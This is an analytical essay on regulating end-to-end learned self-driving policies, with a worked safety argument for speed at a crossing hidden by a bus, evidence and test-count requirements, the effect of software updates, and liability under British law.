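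The general standard is again a competent and careful human driver. Under proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer would explain how it interprets that standard, and no single method would be preferred. One company might compare its car with a mathematical model of an attentive driver, while another might list such a driver's behaviours. The two methods could permit different speeds past the same parked van.

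In October 2026 Japan told the UN working group that end-to-end learned driving systems offer limited visibility into their decisions and make crashes hard to trace to a cause, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan proposed first listing the issues, then deciding whether such systems need their own requirements. The subject is on the agenda for the group's meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December. Britain has pointed out a more basic flaw in Regulation 185, which has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements.

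### A sample argument: the hidden crossing

Suppose a developer wants to support the claim that, near an obscured crossing, the policy does not accept more pedestrian risk to save time than a stated limit allows. If that limit is 30 million seconds of delay per casualty avoided, as in the first illustration of a trade-off rate, the policy must slow down whenever doing so would cause less delay than that per casualty avoided.

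To test the claim, the developer has to convert the limit into a speed. In one example, a bus at a stop hides the pavement beside a zebra crossing. The car covers the last 30 metres at 30, 20 or 10 km/h, takes one second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If someone steps out, the car is equally likely to be at any distance up to 30 metres from the crossing, and it hits them if it can't stop in time. For simplicity, every collision counts as one casualty.

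| Speed | Time for the last 30 m | Stopping distance | Share of people stepping out whom the car hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 3.6 seconds | 13.3 m | 44% |
| 20 km/h | 5.4 seconds | 7.8 m | 26% |
| 10 km/h | 10.8 seconds | 3.3 m | 11% |

Let $q$ be the chance that someone steps out during one pass. Slowing from 30 to 20 km/h costs 1.8 seconds and avoids a collision in about 18% of those cases, so the delay per casualty avoided is

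$$\frac{1.8}{0.184\,q} \approx \frac{9.8}{q} \text{ seconds}$$

Slowing further, from 20 to 10 km/h, costs about $37/q$ seconds per casualty avoided. The speed that the limit requires therefore depends on $q$:

| Chance that someone steps out | Delay per casualty avoided, 30 to 20 km/h | Delay per casualty avoided, 20 to 10 km/h | Required speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 million seconds | 3.7 million seconds | 10 km/h |
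| 1 in 1 million | 9.8 million seconds | 37 million seconds | 20 km/h |
| 1 in 10 million | 98 million seconds | 370 million seconds | 30 km/h |

The developer also has to state whose time counts. If three cars are following, slowing to 20 km/h delays four vehicles, and at a chance of one in a million the total delay rises to 39 million seconds per casualty avoided. The same limit would then let the policy stay at 30 km/h. An imitation-trained policy has absorbed some answer to this question from drivers who felt pressured by the cars behind them.

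Suppose the developer counts only its own car's delay and estimates the chance at one in a million. The policy must then approach at 20 km/h or less. The argument needs three sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **Detection:** the policy registers the hidden pavement, and starts braking within one second of a person coming into view | Closed-loop runs that time the braking, with people of different sizes and in different light |
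| **Response:** the policy slows to 20 km/h because the crossing is hidden | Counterfactual pairs with and without the bus, the crossing and other traffic |
| **Coverage:** the tested scenes represent the crossings the car will meet | A survey of crossings in the service area, and a count of the tested combinations |

Detection directly affects the required speed. If the policy took 1.5 seconds to start braking, its stopping distance from 20 km/h would be 10.5 metres, and it would hit 35% rather than 26% of the people who step out. Evidence that the network encodes pedestrians is not enough, since the policy may not use that information when planning.

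The response sub-claim needs paired runs because a policy may slow for the wrong reason. If it slows only when the car ahead does, it will pass the test in traffic but fail on an empty street. The developer can remove the car ahead and see whether the policy still slows. The six public policies that Yang and colleagues tested rarely adjusted their plans even for visible pedestrians, so the developer should not assume that a policy will respond to hidden ones.

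Some failures will remain, and the developer has to say how many it accepts. Suppose it allows the policy to exceed 20 km/h on one approach in 1,000. Under the zero-event bound used on Tesla's European tests, 3,000 independent runs without a failure would support this limit at 95% confidence. If one run failed, the developer would need about 4,700 runs in total. If a fleet passed such crossings a million times a day, failures at the permitted rate would cause about one extra casualty every 15 years.

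Covering every combination of conditions is harder, because six kinds of obstruction, four crossing layouts, three levels of light, three kinds of weather, five kinds of pedestrian and four traffic conditions make 4,320 combinations. A policy that always failed in just one of them, such as one with a wheelchair user emerging from behind a skip on a wet night, would fail in only 0.02% of evenly spread tests and comfortably meet an overall limit of 0.1%. Principle 6 of the British draft warns against disproportionate risk to any group, so the developer should report results for each combination as well as the average.

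Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* interprets the UN regulation as requiring evidence of such coverage, and Foretellix sells methods for producing that evidence. But no list of combinations can include an obstruction nobody thought of.

### Where the argument is weakest

The weakest part of the argument is the estimate of how often people step out. The second table shows that a tenfold error in this estimate changes the required speed from 20 km/h to either 10 or 30 km/h. A policy could pass every test at 20 km/h and still violate the stated limit because the developer had underestimated that frequency.

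A pilot the size of Wayve's can't provide the estimate. If 15 cars each passed 50 hidden crossings a day, they would complete a million passes in 3.7 years, and on average one person would step out in that time. An estimate accurate to within about 20% needs around 100 such events, which would take 365 years.

Roadside cameras could collect the data much sooner. At 1,000 crossings with 10,000 cars a day each, and with the pavement hidden for one car in 20, recording a hundred events would take about 200 days. But the average would mix quiet streets with school gates, where people may step out far more often, so the developer would need separate estimates. The same limit would then require different speeds in different places.

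Near misses might be used instead of casualties to measure safety. The European Commission told the UN group about research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes that tested possible early-warning measurements. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of crashes from normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832. Both are useful warning signs, but the distance to the vehicle ahead does not measure the risk to a child behind a bus.

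### After a software update

A software update does not affect the limit, the survey of crossings or the estimate of how often people step out. It can invalidate the evidence for detection and response, because that evidence describes a particular set of network weights. Retraining a policy to handle roundabouts can alter how it approaches crossings, even if engineers changed nothing related to pedestrians.

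In experiments by Luo and colleagues, teaching a policy about stop signs weakened its ability to avoid pedestrians. A company that had released the retrained policy under the old safety case would have relied on evidence that no longer applied.

The developer can repeat the simulated tests in three days with 1,000 simulators running in parallel. Running all 4,320 combinations 3,000 times takes about 13 million runs, each lasting 20 seconds. The developer should run the old and new versions on the same scenes to catch any change in speed near crossings, even when both versions pass. Track and road tests take much longer, and they also provide the evidence that the simulator can be trusted.

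Frequent updates also create a statistical problem. A policy that fails on average once in 1,000 approaches has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. If a company released 26 such versions a year, the chance that at least one passed would be about 73%. Developers also weaken the test if they adjust a policy until it passes the same scenes, so an assessor should keep some scenes secret.

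In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that regulators supervise how a company manages data, training and changes to its models, instead of approving each model update. Approving every small update would slow repairs as well as new features. But a company can follow a sound process and still release a policy that passes crossings faster than the last one. For trade-offs like the one at the crossing, the process would need a limit and a rule that any update exceeding it goes back to the regulator.

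### Answering for a choice nobody stated

The British system makes clear which company must respond if a self-driving car injures someone. This is useful because investigators will not have to decide whether a passenger should have been watching. But a company can be responsible for an injury without being able to explain the car's choice. It could pay compensation for a collision at a hidden crossing, retrain its network, and still not know how much risk its cars had been taking to save time.

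Outcomes alone may not show that balance for a long time. Two fleets could have the same number of casualties per kilometre even if one slows carefully at crossings but pulls out into small gaps between cars, while the other leaves wide gaps but drives quickly past pavements that are hidden from view. Drivers bear more of the risk from the first fleet, and pedestrians bear more of the risk from the second. A regulator that compared only total casualties per kilometre would treat the fleets as equally safe.

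If the regulator sets no limit and the company states none, the car passes the bus at roughly the speed of the drivers in its training data, adjusted by whatever the developer later rewarded. Under the draft principles, an assessor could object to an obviously reckless policy but would find it hard to object to one that passes at 30 km/h when other people think 20 is right. The department left explainability out of the principles because it believes other parts of the framework can handle it better. Even a full explanation of how the network works would not determine which speed is acceptable.

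The authorisation process could require companies to state limits for a short list of common conflicts, including hidden crossings, and to support them with tests like those above. One objection is that such numbers would look more precise than they are, since the estimate of how often people step out could be wrong by a factor of ten. The regulator could instead set a speed for each type of crossing and publish the risk it assumed. Companies may also resist because they don't want a record of the trade-off that they might have to disclose. Ford's reputation suffered lasting damage from a 1970s memo that weighed the cost of safer fuel systems against burn deaths valued at $200,000 each. A company can avoid creating such a record by never calculating its trade-off, so the regulator has good reason to ask for the calculation.

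### The comparison with licensed drivers

One could reply that candidates for a driving licence don't have to state how many seconds of delay they would accept for a pedestrian's safety either, and few could answer truthfully. An examiner watches them drive and judges whether they are competent. DVSA and Britain's type-approval agency have adapted the framework for driving examiners into a set of behavioural competencies for automated vehicles, which the department intends to use in pilot schemes first.

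People's accounts of why they braked are often unreliable, and Alpamayo's written reasons are no better, so a regulator should trust observed behaviour more than explanations. It would be odd to refuse a policy a licence because it cannot reliably explain its actions.

The comparison is a much weaker argument against stated limits. A driving test can be short because the examiner already knows a lot about people. Someone who stops for an adult on a crossing will almost certainly stop for a person in a wheelchair. An examiner can't assume this of a network, which may have learned to brake for a cue that happened to accompany the adult.

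If one human driver in 100 ignored hidden crossings, 10,000 newly licensed drivers would include about 100 who did. If 10,000 cars ran a learned policy with the same fault, all of them would ignore hidden crossings. If the regulator had a 1% chance of approving such a policy by mistake, the expected number of dangerous cars would again be 100, but the whole risk would depend on one decision. The regulator should therefore be prepared to spend far more on that decision than on one person's driving test.

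Unlike a network, human drivers can also be hurt, lose their licence or go to prison, and most would be horrified to injure a child. These pressures affect choices that no examiner observed. Imitation can copy some of the resulting caution, but no such pressure makes the policy more careful on a street unlike those in its recordings.

A regulator can run a policy through the same hidden crossing 3,000 times, then remove the bus, add a queue behind the car and start again. It could never do this with a person, and licensing for human drivers relies on brief observation partly because nothing better is practical.

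### Using liability to set the price

Regulators might avoid choosing a limit by making companies pay for the harm their cars cause. Widen and Koopman, in *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), propose that the law treat the automated system as a "computer driver" with the same duty of care as a human, and hold the manufacturer responsible if the system drives negligently. A court would compare the car's conduct with a careful person's, so an injured pedestrian wouldn't have to find the flaw in the network.

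Britain already has a simpler route to compensation. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The Act relied on the transport secretary to list the vehicles it covered (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, *Automated vehicles*, 2026). Insurers would have a reason to ask for a safety case before setting a premium, and could charge more for a driving policy that drives quickly past crossings.

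Liability implies a trade-off rate. Suppose a casualty costs a company £100,000 in damages and premiums, and each hour of delay costs it £12 in lost fares. The company breaks even at about 8,300 hours, or 30 million seconds, of delay per casualty avoided, which happens to match the limit in the sample argument. When the chance of someone stepping out is one in a million, this company profits by slowing to 20 km/h. If the average cost of a casualty fell to £30,000, the rate would fall to 9 million seconds, and the company would profit by staying at 30 km/h.

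Courts do not set damages with such speeds in mind. The 2018 Act reduces a payment if the injured person was partly to blame, and an insurer may well argue that this applies to someone who stepped out from behind a bus. The reduction lowers damages for collisions at exactly the places where pedestrians are hardest to see. Damages also come only after an injury, so a small fleet could pass hidden crossings too fast for years without paying any.

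To respond to the price, a company has to decide whether slowing near hidden crossings is worth £12 an hour. For that, it needs to estimate how often people step out and measure how fast its policy drives there. It needed the same evidence for the safety case.
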